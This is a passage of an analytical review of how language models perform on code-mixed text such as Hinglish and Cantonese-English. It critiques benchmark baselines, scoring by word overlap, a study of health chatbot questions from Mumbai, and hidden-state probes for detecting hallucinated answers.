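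Sarvam-1's scores fit this well. Across the nine Indian languages it was tested in, its accuracy ranged from 0.439 (Hindi) to 0.637 (Marathi). On the mixed questions, it scored between 0.725 and 0.738 in all nine, against 0.737 in English. The standard error is about 0.009, so the nine mixed scores are practically the same as each other and as the English one. If answering correctly had depended on the Hindi or Marathi parts of the questions, the mixed scores should have varied with the model's very different abilities in those languages.

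Giving the model candidate answers may also have helped. Mazumder and colleagues describe two baseline prompts, one with a list of possible answers and one without, and it isn't clear which produced the main scores. A list makes a question easier in any language, but if the candidates for a mixed question are in English, the model only has to match an English name to an English option, whereas for a Hindi question it has to work in Hindi throughout. CodeMixQA gives models no options and asks about much more obscure facts, so misunderstanding a question is more likely to affect the answer.

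The list of candidate answers can also clarify an ambiguous question. One item asks which country Ronaldo is a citizen of, and the correct answer is Brazil. In Hindi, the model answered Portugal, which is right for Cristiano Ronaldo but was not among the candidates.

Finally, the Hindi baseline may be harder than it should be. Google Translate produced the single-language questions, and the native speakers checked the templates, not every completed question. One printed Hindi example contains the phrase सिसिली का साम्राज्य की ("of the Kingdom of Sicily"), where the grammar requires के instead of का. The name went into the template without the change of form that Hindi needs there. English names don't change form, so mixed questions avoid this problem.

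The gap of 0.05 is therefore a reasonable estimate for users who keep all the important words in English. Someone who asks "Bharat ki capital kya hai?" names the country in Hindi and may benefit less.

### Translating without writing it down

If English words help this much, perhaps a model could supply them itself. Mazumder and colleagues tested a prompt they call Translate-in-Thought. The question stays entirely in the Indian language, and the prompt tells the model to convert it internally into English and output only the answer. A variant asks for an internal conversion into mixed text. They compared this with prompts that had the model write out the translation first. For Hindi questions, accuracy was:

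| Model | Ordinary prompt | Silent translation | Written translation | English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.592 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.842 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.719 | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.523 | 0.830 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.258 | 0.222 | 0.177 | 0.744 |

Averaged over all languages and models, the best silent prompts gained 0.181 and the best written ones 0.190. For Llama 8B, the silent English prompt took 0.09 seconds per question and the written one took 0.12. The smallest Llama model got worse in Hindi with either kind of translation, probably because it could not translate well enough.

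It is doubtful that the models translated anything, though. The Translate-in-Thought prompt also includes candidate answers, a fixed output format and three worked examples in that format. The ordinary prompt has worked examples too, but in a plainer style and possibly without candidate answers. The published comparisons don't include a fair control, which would be the Translate-in-Thought prompt without the sentence about translating.

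Two other results also suggest that the gains came mostly from the parts the prompts share, rather than from the instruction to translate. Asking for English and asking for mixed text produced similar average gains (0.178 and 0.165). And the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training in following instructions, scored higher with these prompts than the instruction-tuned version in all five languages tested. If the instruction to translate were responsible, the instruction-tuned version should have scored higher.

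Mazumder and colleagues also conclude that the "flip point" from wrong to right answers lies between the Indian language and mixed text, with full English adding little. Qwen 14B got 1,248 Hindi questions wrong with the ordinary prompt. The silent mixed-text prompt corrected 805 of them, and the silent English prompt then corrected only 58 more. But any question that both prompts could fix counts towards the one that came first. The English prompt had the higher overall accuracy, so it would have accounted for most of the corrections if it had come first.

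### Why might English words help?

The simplest explanation is that English words are better cues for facts that a model learned mostly from English text. "Kingdom of Sicily" may bring back the right fact where the Hindi name does not. Mazumder and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B by changing the name and the rest of the question separately. In Telugu, the results were:

| Name | Rest of the question | Accuracy |
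|---|---|---|
| Telugu | Telugu | 0.509 |
| Telugu | English | 0.508 |
| English | Telugu | 0.635 |
| English | English | 0.842 |

Putting only the name into English gained 0.126, while putting everything except the name into English made no difference. This is the most direct evidence for the cue explanation, but an English name alone recovers well under half of the gap. Understanding the rest of the question seems to help only once the model has recognised the name, and answering in English may also help.

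Tokenisation could also affect accuracy. Tokenisers tend to split words in less common scripts into many short pieces, which may be harder for a model to interpret. Across the 18 Indian languages, accuracy tended to be lower where token sequences were longer (correlations of −0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B, −0.69 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.57 for Qwen 2.5 14B). But a language with little training data will usually have both a tokeniser poorly suited to it and fewer facts for the model to learn, so the correlation can't show which of the two lowers accuracy.

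In the more informative romanisation test, Latin letters alone helped much less than English words did, which suggests that script is a minor factor. However, the paper's transliterations turn "Sicily" into *sīsīlī*, with accents that hardly anyone would type, so the model may still not recognise the name in a romanised question. German and French provide better evidence because they already use Latin letters. English nouns raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.54 in German and from 0.52 to 0.55 in French, so the benefit doesn't require a change of script.

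A third possibility is that models process every language in an internal form that is close to English, so that English words need less conversion. Park, Yoon and colleagues' comparison of internal representations, described earlier, bears on this. They averaged a model's internal vectors over the words of each question and computed a score they call anchor bias:

Anchor bias = similarity(mixed, English) − similarity(mixed, other language)

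A positive value means the mixed question is closer to English. The similarities need correcting because even unrelated questions can have very similar vectors. If μ is the average similarity of unrelated questions, a raw similarity s becomes (s − μ) / (1 − μ). For example, if μ is 0.90, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.5.

The average anchor bias was +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for those with the other language's grammar. The questions closer to English also lost less accuracy, 3.5 points compared with 6.2. Because the two kinds of question also differ in how much English they contain, as the previous section explained, these results may not be evidence of an English-centred process. Word order alone had a fairly small effect. On a scale where plain English is 1 and plain Korean is −1, English words in Korean order averaged 0.65 and Korean words in English order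 averaged −0.88.

Comparisons between languages support the explanation less well. Mixed questions in Toba Batak were by far the closest to English, yet they scored below average under all four ways of mixing. Marathi questions were among the furthest from English but scored above average under three of the four. Closeness to English may sometimes just mean that the model represents the other language poorly.

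Park, Yoon and colleagues also replaced English with Spanish and required answers in Spanish. Five models averaged 11.1 on purely Spanish questions, 6.8 on questions that mixed Spanish with another language, and 3.8 on questions in the other language alone. Spanish words therefore helped much as English ones did. This suggests that models benefit from words in the language they handle better, or in the language of the required answer, and that English is usually that language.

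In the last 30% of each model's layers, the researchers then moved the internal vectors for the non-English words part of the way towards the average vector of the English words in the same question. Scores rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points in all 13 models, more than when the researchers moved the vectors in a random direction. For Mistral 7B, though, the difference was small, with a gain of 0.53 points compared with 0.43 for the random direction. The largest improvement, in Qwen3.6 35B (2026), recovered a little under a third of what the model had lost relative to English. The position of the non-English words' vectors therefore seems to affect the answers, but it is probably not the main reason for the loss.

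The evidence is strongest for the cue explanation, at least for simple facts about named things. If English nouns help with a test like XNLI, where there is no fact to recall, the reason is less clear. Mohamed and colleagues' figures for English words in other languages combine all three tests.

### Do larger models close the gap?

Yang and Chai (2025), in *CodeMixBench*, had GPT-4 Turbo write mixed versions of several English tests. They cover a wide range of model sizes, though all the models date from 2023 or 2024. These are the MMLU scores, in per cent:

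| Model | English | Spanish-English | Hindi-English | Tamil-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3 | 69.2 | 55.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 86.3 | 82.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 62.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.3 | 69.3 | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 75.5 | 74.2 | 59.7 | 52.3 |

For Hindi-English, the loss shrank from 10.9 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.5 in GPT-4o, and from 8.7 to 2.6 between the two Llama models. But the larger Mixtral model lost 15.8 points, slightly more than the smaller one's 14.9, and even GPT-4o lost 14.8 points in Tamil-English. Size alone is evidently not enough to reduce the loss, and the languages in the training data probably matter too.

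Yang and Chai also mixed languages in TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses the true answer over a common misconception. This is closer to testing honesty than an exam question is. In Hindi-English, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 64.3% to 48.1%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 81.8% to 78.5%.

The English questions in the MMLU comparison were a separate random sample of 1,000, so differences of two or three points may come from the questions themselves. This could explain why some models appear to do better in Spanish-English than in English. The comparison also has no baseline in the other language alone, so GPT-4o's large loss in Tamil-English could come from the mixing or from the model being weak in Tamil.

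Yang and Chai attribute the larger losses partly to linguistic distance from English, but the amount of training data fits these results better. Chinese is at least as distant from English as Hindi is, yet GPT-4o lost only 2.6 points in Chinese-English. Chinese makes up 4.4% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages often used for training, while Hindi makes up 0.19% and Tamil 0.04%.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUBENCH*, are less optimistic about size and conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust to mixing. Their benchmark covers 61 languages, and its mixed version replaces whole parts of a test item at random, so the instructions might be in English, the question in Thai and the answer options in German. This differs from mixing within a sentence, and few users would write this way. Smaller models often scored higher on these mixtures than their average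 over single languages, apparently because some of the parts were in English. Larger models gained less or scored below their single-language average.

The different baselines again explain much of this. Yang and Chai measured the loss from English, which shrinks as a model improves in the other language. Han and colleagues measured the gain over an average of many languages, which shrinks for the same reason. The Arabic results from Mohamed and colleagues show both changes. Between Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, the gap between English and Arabic narrowed from 0.14 to 0.06. The loss from putting Arabic nouns into English fell from 0.09 to 0.04, and the gain from putting English nouns into Arabic fell from 0.05 to 0.03. A smaller gain alone is therefore not a sign that larger models handle mixed text badly. A score below both single languages would be such a sign, and Qwen 72B had one on English with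 French nouns, but the shortfall was only 0.03.

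## Mixed text written by people: Hinglish and Cantonese-English

The mixed questions in the experiments so far were written by programs or models. It is hard to say whether the results hold for what bilingual people type, because the main tests with human-written questions lack matching single-language baselines. Those tests do show models misunderstanding what the person wants to know, a kind of error that short factual questions rarely bring out.

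### Health questions from Mumbai

The Myna Mahila Foundation, an Indian women's health charity, piloted a chatbot on sexual and reproductive health with 488 women in Mumbai's informal settlements. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the women typed or spoke 4,858 questions. The charity removed identifying details and passed the questions to Dey, S and colleagues (2026), who describe them in *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*. After dropping greetings, near-duplicates and questions of one or two words, the researchers had 4,161, averaging about 10.6 words. Three examples:

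| Question | Meaning | Topic and subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Periods agar monthly na aaye to kya karen? | What can I do if my periods don't come monthly? | Menstrual health: cycle information |
| Gabhnirodhak goliyan lene se pehle mujhe doctor se kya puchna chahiye? | What do I need to ask a doctor before I take the pill? | Contraception: usage guidance |
| Kitni der jinda rahte hain sperm? | For how long can sperm survive? | Sexual health: reproductive anatomy |

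Dey and colleagues class 61.5% of the questions as romanised Hindi and 38.4% as mixing Hindi and English within a sentence. The distinction is not sharp, because they count a question as Hindi if its English words are everyday loans such as "periods" or "condom".

Two annotators with public health backgrounds sorted the questions into 8 topics and 40 subtopics. Contraception was the largest topic (34%), followed by menstrual health (27%). The researchers then had 15 models choose a topic and a subtopic for each question from the list of labels. This task tested whether the models could identify intent, meaning what the user is asking for, and did not require them to answer the questions.

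The main score, hierarchical F1, gives partial credit. Each question has two correct labels and the model predicts two, so a model that gets only the topic right earns half a point. The score therefore works out as:

Hierarchical F1 = share with both labels right + ½ × share with only the topic right

For GPT-5, that is 0.683 + ½ × 0.203, or about 0.784. The table splits the scores of eight models in this way.

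| Model | Both right | Only topic right | Topic wrong | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 68.3% | 20.3% | 11.4% | 0.784 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 67.5% | 20.7% | 11.8% | 0.779 |
| Sarvam-M (2025) | 64.7% | 22.0% | 13.3% | 0.757 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 63.9% | 21.2% | 14.9% | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 63.0% | 22.3% | 14.7% | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 49.1% | 27.8% | 23.1% | 0.630 |
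| Airavata (2024) | 22.6% | 35.5% | 41.9% | 0.404 |
| AryaBhatta (2024) | 15.7% | 41.7% | 42.6% | 0.365 |

GPT-5 did best, but it chose at least one wrong label for almost a third of the questions, and its lead over GPT-4o is not statistically significant. Sarvam-M, an open-weight model for Indian languages, came third. AryaBhatta, also built for Indian languages, got both labels right less than 16.2% of the time, the score a program would have got by always choosing "cycle information".

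Dey and colleagues credit Sarvam-M's result mainly to training data that suits Indian users. The model is also larger, with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with 7 to 12 billion for the other Indian models. They acknowledge that the study can't fully separate the effects of training data and size.

### Misreading a question

For each of six models, the researchers looked at 50 questions that the model had labelled wrongly. Some errors were clear misreadings. *Safaiya kaise karwate hain?* literally means "How do you get cleaning done?", but *safaiya* is a common euphemism for abortion. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet interpreted the euphemism correctly. Sarvam-M, Llama 3.3 70B and the other two models interpreted the question as being about hygiene, menstruation or general health.

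Another user wrote "1 sal se bacha rukhne ke liye try kar rahe hai", meaning she and her partner had been trying for a baby for a year, and asked what to do now. *Rukna* usually means "to stop", but *bacha rukna* means to conceive. Again, only GPT-5 and Claude chose the right labels. The other models treated the message as a question about preventing pregnancy.

All six models failed on a question about what happens in family planning "agar koi mahila test tube karvati hai" ("if a woman has test tube done"). The user meant in-vitro fertilisation, but the models chose contraception or sterilisation. This is an exception to the finding that English words are good cues, because "family planning" suggests contraception and "test tube" has a local meaning that is uncommon in English text.

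A misreading like this can produce a wrong answer even when the model has learned the relevant facts. Suppose a chatbot answers the woman who wants a baby with an accurate account of contraceptive pills. The same model might have given her good fertility advice if she had asked in plain English. Someone who checked its answer against a medical reference would find no errors. The model's confidence might also be high, and even justified for the question it answered.

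However, a model could mislabel a question and still give sound advice. This applies even to an error that Dey and colleagues consider clinically important, in which three of the six models put a question about vomiting in the fifth month of pregnancy under "Pregnancy Information" instead of "Antepartum". They also accept that some of the "wrong" labels are plausible, as when GPT-5 put a question about whether Muslims accept family planning under cultural and religious norms. The models had only the names of the labels, while the annotators had a manual that defined them and still did not always agree (their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.83).

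GPT-5 therefore probably misunderstood people at a lower rate than its 31.7% error rate, but Dey and colleagues don't say how many errors were of each type. The overall score is also a poor measure of the most serious errors, because only 26 questions were about abortion and 53 about infertility. A model could get all 79 completely wrong and lose less than 0.02 from its overall score.

The study also can't show whether mixing languages caused any of the errors, because it has no English or Devanagari version of the questions and no separate scores for the romanised Hindi and the mixed ones. *Safaiya* and *bacha rukna* are Hindi expressions, so a model that misreads them in Hinglish would probably misread them in Hindi too. The researchers asked each model for a confidence score between 0 and 1 but left those scores for later analysis, which could show whether models are less confident when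 they misread this kind of text.

### Expert-written questions in IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test that scores answers to 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life, written in 12 languages, including Hinglish and English. OpenAI included Hinglish because code-switching is common in conversation. The 261 experts who helped create the test, including journalists and linguists, wrote the questions directly in each language instead of translating them from English.

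For each question, an expert also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric, a list of things an answer should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of available points earned. A score of 44% therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the answers were right. An answer loses points for a false statement only if the statement breaks one of the criteria, so an answer with an error the expert didn't foresee could still get full marks.

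OpenAI published the results as charts. The exam-preparation site Adda247 reports in *IndQA* that GPT-5 scored about 44% in Hinglish, 45% in Hindi and 34.9% overall. AI CERTs, a certification company, also puts Hinglish and Hindi in the mid-40s. These second-hand figures may not be exact. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and although OpenAI said it looked forward to sharing results for future models, no later Hinglish scores seem to be public.

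OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages because the questions are not the same in each. The similar scores of 44% and 45% are therefore weak evidence that mixing in English makes almost no difference. If the Hinglish set had more questions about films and the Hindi set more about classical literature, the scores could match even if the model understood one language much better.

The way OpenAI selected the questions makes comparison harder still. It tested each one on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. To see how this can hide a difference, imagine that experts write 100 questions in each language:

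| | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 100 | 100 |
| Questions most models fail | 40 | 70 |
| Questions kept | 40 | 70 |
| Share of kept questions most models fail | 100% | 100% |

The models are much worse at the Hinglish questions, but the filter removes the questions they can answer, so the two final sets look equally hard. OpenAI points out that the filter could also put its own models at a disadvantage against others, and recommends using IndQA to follow progress within one family of models. Adda247 reports that the overall score rose from 20.3% for GPT-4o to 34.9% for GPT-5.

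IndQA could still supply one of the missing baselines. OpenAI included an English translation of every question so that people could check the test. Running a model on the Hinglish questions and then on their translations, with the same rubrics, would show how much lower it scores in Hinglish than in English. OpenAI reports no such comparison.

### Cantonese with and without English

For Cantonese, the right baseline is less obvious, because Hong Kong people write Chinese in two ways. In formal writing they use Written Chinese, which is close to Mandarin, and in messages and on social media they often write Cantonese as they speak it. *Low-Resource NMT* (2025), a paper on machine translation, gives a sentence in both forms. It means "I'll only have time to call him later":

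- Written Chinese: 我稍後才有時間打電話給他
- Cantonese: 我一陣先有時間call佢

The English word is only one of the differences between the two sentences, since the words for "later", "only" and "him" change too. If a model does worse on the second sentence, the cause could be "call" or the Cantonese around it. To tell which, a test would need a third version, in Cantonese but without "call".

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *HKCanto-Eval*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on Cantonese and on knowledge of Hong Kong. One part uses the 14,042 MMLU exam questions in English and in a Cantonese translation by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Accuracy averaged 7.5 points lower in Cantonese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell the least, from 85.0% to 81.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell the most, from 69.0% to 56.4%. Translation errors may explain some of the drop.

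Other parts cover Hong Kong exams, pronunciation, the structure of characters, translation, summarising and sentiment. There are also 277 questions on local culture, such as where the Demae Itcho noodles sold in Hong Kong come from. Of the human volunteers, 94% knew the answer to the noodle question, but only two of the 23 models did. On Cantonese slang and expressions, people scored 85.8%. The best model, SenseChat, scored 79.6% with five worked examples before each question and 61.4% without them.

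None of these results isolates the effect of English words. The researchers and their volunteers wrote 244 of the cultural questions and deliberately kept them in "pure Cantonese". English comes up mainly in the translation task, where annotators could mark "unnatural code-mixing" as one of twelve kinds of error, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how often they did. Some of the restaurant reviews and Facebook comments in the sentiment task probably contain English, but the ones that do aren't scored separately. HKCanto-Eval has the same exam questions in English and Cantonese, the two baselines a mixed test would need, but has no mixed version.

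CLEVA-Cantonese, a platform launched by the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in October 2025, comes closer in its aims. CUHK (2025) says it can evaluate everyday written Cantonese, including slang, romanisation and switching with English or Mandarin. CUHK plans to keep adding new material from partners such as Phoenix TV, so that models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. In a first round of tests, even the latest models had trouble with Cantonese grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. But the launch statement gives no scores for individual models and no separate result for text with English words, so CLEVA-Cantonese has not isolated the effect of those words either.

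Both projects came after the Yue-Benchmark, from the paper *How Well Do LLMs Handle Cantonese?* (2024), which is now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark relied largely on tests translated from other languages. Cheng and colleagues criticise it for focusing on American and mainland Chinese topics and for poor translations. One translation describes a three-year-old girl as 三年大, using 年, the word for a calendar year, instead of 歲, the word for a year of age.

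The nearest thing to a comparison of Chinese with and without English words is *CS3-Bench* (2025), which tests voice assistants on spoken questions that are mostly in Mandarin with some English, such as the name of a cliff or a term like "cosplay". Every model did significantly worse on these than on single-language questions. This contrasts with the written tests in which English words raised accuracy. One possible reason is that voice models, unlike text models, first have to recognise English words in the middle of Mandarin speech. Another is that models already good at Mandarin have less to gain from English.

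Pubrio's *Cantonese Voice Benchmark*, a company test of Cantonese phone assistants, includes an example of how honesty could be checked on mixed text. A caller who needs ten sessions of physiotherapy asks, "我份plan cover唔cover到?" ("Does my plan cover it?"). In the good answer, the assistant confirms that the policy includes physiotherapy, explains that it can't see the limits, and offers to check. In the bad one, it promises full cover for up to twenty sessions a year, details that aren't in the policy. The caller repeats the English verb around the Cantonese word for "not", as Cantonese grammar requires in this kind of question, a pattern that swapping English nouns into a Cantonese sentence wouldn't produce.

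### What synthetic text leaves out

Standard measures of mixing can miss differences between human and synthetic text. The Mumbai questions have an average Code-Mixing Index of 37.4 under the older definition, which does not count switch points. IndicTalk's model-written conversations in nine languages average 37.8.

The Mumbai figure is also fairly rough, because Dey and colleagues used a program to pick out the English words and counted the rest as Hindi. "Periods agar monthly na aaye to kya karen?" has two English words out of eight, for a score of 25. But *to* here is Hindi for "then", and if the program mistook it for the English word, the score would be 37.5.

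Spelling is the clearest difference. One woman wrote "Det ke pahele piryat q aata hai" to ask why her period comes early. *Det* is "date", *piryat* is "period", and *q* stands for *kyun* ("why") because the two sound similar. Another question spells *kyun* as *kau*. Some of the spellings may come from software that transcribed spoken questions, but a chatbot would have to handle those too.

These spellings matter for the finding that English words bring accuracy close to the English level, because the models that wrote the synthetic questions normally spell English words correctly. If "period" works as a cue because it appears so often in the English text the model was trained on, *piryat* is likely to work less well. The benefit may therefore be smaller for people who spell English words by ear. Researchers could easily test this by correcting the spelling of the Mumbai questions, changing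 nothing else and comparing the scores.

Slang and euphemism are missing from synthetic questions for a different reason. Most of these questions start in English, and a model that translates "How is an abortion done?" will probably use "abortion" or the standard Hindi word, whereas people often ask about taboo subjects indirectly. Real questions also differ in content. One pregnant woman asked whether she would have a daughter if she kept looking at women who had only daughters. A good answer has to correct that belief, which questions like those in SimpleQA don't require.

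Synthetic factual questions also tend to lack discourse markers, the small words that organise a conversation or show the speaker's attitude. "Yeh safe hai na?" means "This is safe, right?", and the final *na* suggests that the writer hopes for a yes. A model that tends to agree with its users might answer this differently from a neutral question. In the question about monthly periods, however, *na* means "not". The two words look the same in Latin letters, so a model has to use context to tell them apart.

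Personal habits are harder to reproduce in synthetic tests. People differ in which words they say in English, how they spell Hindi and how often they switch, but a synthetic test usually reflects one model following a few prompts. Each of the women in Mumbai asked about ten questions, so the data could in principle show whether models fail some women much more often than others. A single average doesn't show these differences, and someone who always writes *piryat* may get consistently worse answers than it suggests.

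Grammar may be a smaller problem. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, collected up to 1,000 naturally occurring mixed sentences for each of 11 language pairs and made a slightly altered copy of each sentence. Bilingual people consistently preferred the originals. Larger models more consistently gave the originals a higher probability, especially when the change involved grammatical words such as articles and prepositions. Models therefore detect unnatural mixing, as the human raters of CodeMixQA did, but they don't necessarily answer less probable sentences less well. Mohamed and colleagues found that swapping random words did little more harm than swapping nouns grammatically. Odd grammar alone is thus unlikely to make synthetic tests very misleading about accuracy, and their lack of misspellings and euphemisms is probably more serious.

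## Detecting false answers to Hinglish questions

If models misread some mixed questions, a program that flags answers likely to be wrong would help. One way to build it is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, which are the internal representations each layer produces for every token. A probe can often predict whether an answer is right.

Most research on probes has used text in one language. In September 2026, Singh tested whether a probe trained on English or Hindi also works on Hinglish. The scores were very high, but Singh's method of labelling the answers probably inflated them.

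### Training the probe

Singh's 5,674 questions are in English, Hindi and synthetic Hinglish. Each comes with a passage that contains the answer, so they test reading rather than memory. In the Hinglish versions, Singh aimed to replace 40% of the Hindi content words with English ones. Three small open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered every question.

For each model, the experiment went as follows:

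1. The model answers each question. An English instruction asks for a short answer based only on the passage.
2. A program labels the answer "faithful" if it shares enough words with a reference answer, and "hallucinated" if it does not.
3. Singh runs the question and answer through the model again and saves the hidden states at two points, the last token of the prompt (before the answer begins) and the last token of the answer.
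4. Singh picks one layer and one of these points, and trains the probe on the hidden states and labels from the English questions.
5. Singh applies the trained probe, unchanged, to the hidden states from the Hinglish questions, and checks how well its scores separate faithful answers from hallucinated ones.

Singh then repeated steps 4 and 5 with Hindi as the training language. The probe is a logistic regression, which computes:

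P(faithful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Training sets the weights w, one per number, and the constant b. If a weight is positive, a larger value of the corresponding number in h raises the probe's estimate of how likely the answer is to be faithful.

These are the AUROC scores, each from the layer that worked best for the training language:

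| Model | Point | English to English | English to Hinglish | Hindi to Hinglish | Hinglish to Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 0.769 | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer | 0.811 | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.949 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt | 0.755 | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.893 |
| Mistral 7B | Answer | 0.894 | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
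| Qwen 2.5 7B | Answer | 0.837 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

Scores for transfer to Hinglish range from 0.876 to 0.991. Probes trained on Hindi beat those trained on English in all six rows. On average, English-trained probes scored 0.034 lower than probes trained on Hinglish itself, and Hindi-trained probes scored 0.010 higher. Singh concludes that the signal of truthfulness remains strong when the languages are mixed.

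Singh suggests that Hindi transfers better because the Hinglish text keeps Hindi grammar and most of the Hindi script. This is plausible, but the Hinglish questions are also altered copies of the Hindi ones, and Singh trained the Hindi probes on all of the originals. A probe with more weights than training examples can partly memorise which questions the model got wrong, which would raise its score on the Hinglish versions. This would also explain why Hindi-trained probes outscored Hinglish-trained ones for Llama and Mistral, since Singh tested the Hinglish-trained probes only on questions left out of their training. A fairer comparison would exclude every version of a test question from training.

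### The loss comes with Hindi

Llama's rate of faithful answers was 86.4% in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish, so the drop came with Hindi, and mixing in English didn't lower the rate further. Qwen's rates were 81.5%, 3.3% and 5.9%, but its Hindi rate, like Mistral's, was already so low that mixing could hardly reduce it. Even for Llama, mixing could have two effects that cancel out. English words might help the model, as they did on IndicKLAR, but might also lead it to copy English words from the passage into its answer, which then wouldn't match a Hindi reference.

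The mismatch between the English and Hindi questions can't explain most of the gap. Singh took the English questions from XQuAD, a reading test with the same 1,190 questions in each of 12 languages. The Hindi set includes the Hindi versions of those questions, plus about 1,050 from another test, IndicQA, that have no counterpart in the English set. Llama gave about 543 faithful Hindi answers. Even if all of them answered XQuAD questions, Llama's score on those 1,190 questions would be 46%, still 40 points below its English score.

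Another study suggests that the Hindi rates are too low. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, gave XQuAD to the same three models, with the passage, question and answer all in the same language. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100, Qwen averaged 71.6 across the eleven languages other than English, compared with 81.8 in English. Singh's 3.3% is only about 74 faithful answers. Even if all 74 were perfect answers to XQuAD questions and every other answer fell just short of Singh's threshold of 50, Qwen would average at most 53 on the Hindi XQuAD questions.

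A difference this large probably comes more from how Singh prompted the models and scored the answers than from Qwen's weakness in Hindi, though Hindi may be harder for Qwen than most of the other languages. Gao and colleagues put two worked examples before each question to show the model what form the answer should take.

### Right answers that count as false

Singh's program labels an answer faithful if it scores at least 0.5 on word-overlap F1, the measure that Park, Yoon and colleagues used on CodeMixQA questions:

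F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Here is how it would treat four answers to an invented question about who built a tower. The reference is गुस्ताव एफिल (Gustave Eiffel).

| Answer | Meaning | F1 | Label | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| गुस्ताव एफिल | Gustave Eiffel | 1.00 | Faithful | Yes |
| Gustave Eiffel | Gustave Eiffel | 0.00 | Hallucinated | Yes |
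| टावर को गुस्ताव एफिल ने बनाया था | Gustave Eiffel built the tower | 0.44 | Hallucinated | Yes |
| गुस्ताव क्लिम्ट | Gustav Klimt | 0.50 | Faithful | No |

The problem in the second row is the most serious one for Hindi and Hinglish. Singh's instruction to the models is in English and doesn't specify which language to answer in, so a model that reads a Hindi passage and correctly answers in English will usually score zero. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, noticed that models often answered in English when the question was in another language, and rewrote their prompts to prevent it.

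In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) measured how much a change of script can distort scores. They put a Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions. The sentence said only that it was irrelevant and should be ignored. Llama 3.1 8B still used Devanagari in 58% of its answers, and the share of answers scored as false rose from 42% to 71%.

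The researchers then read the answers. Of those that switched script, 148 had been right without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of these were still right but had been marked false, such as "Colombia" written in Devanagari. Correcting those 120 labels lowered the share of false answers to 47%, so most of the apparent rise in false answers came from scoring errors.

In Singh's test the mismatch would be reversed, with English answers and Hindi references, and it could affect some models more than others. In Marwah and colleagues' test, an older version of Mistral 7B and a smaller Qwen 2.5 model almost never switched to Devanagari, which was correct because the questions were in English. But if Singh's Mistral and Qwen models also tend to answer in English, that would help explain why they scored so far below Llama in Hindi.

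Some of the loss is probably real. When Datta and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the capitals of places, its accuracy fell from 69% in English to about 20% in Hindi, even with a prompt that required answers in Hindi. This tested memory, so the loss in reading may be smaller.

Singh acknowledges that word overlap can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently, but expects this to affect all three languages similarly. That seems unlikely when a model answers in English, because doing so could lower its score on questions in the other two languages but not on the English ones.

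### What the probe may be detecting

The same scoring problem could make the probes look better. This is an inference, because Singh doesn't report which language the answers were in. Suppose a model answers 100 Hinglish questions, 75 in English and 25 in Hindi. All 75 English answers count as false, including the correct ones. Of the Hindi answers, 20 match the reference and 5 don't.

A probe that detected only whether an answer was in Hindi, and nothing about whether it was true, would get an AUROC of 0.97 on these labels. Of the 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a "faithful" and a "hallucinated" answer, it would rank 1,500 correctly and tie on the other 100, which gives (1,500 + 50) / 1,600.

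The language of an answer is probably easy to read from the hidden state at its last token. It may also be readable from the state at the end of the prompt, since the model is about to generate its first word. Someone could test this by scoring the probe only on Hindi answers, with labels from a bilingual grader. Singh has released the code and the Hinglish questions, which should make this fairly easy.

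Language detection explains the results of the English-trained probes less well. If nearly all the answers to the English questions were in English, those probes had little chance to learn to tell the languages apart. Yet in every row of the AUROC table they did better on Hinglish than on English, even though probes usually do worse on unfamiliar text. Singh suggests that right and wrong answers may be further apart in a model's hidden states when the model is working in a language it handles badly.

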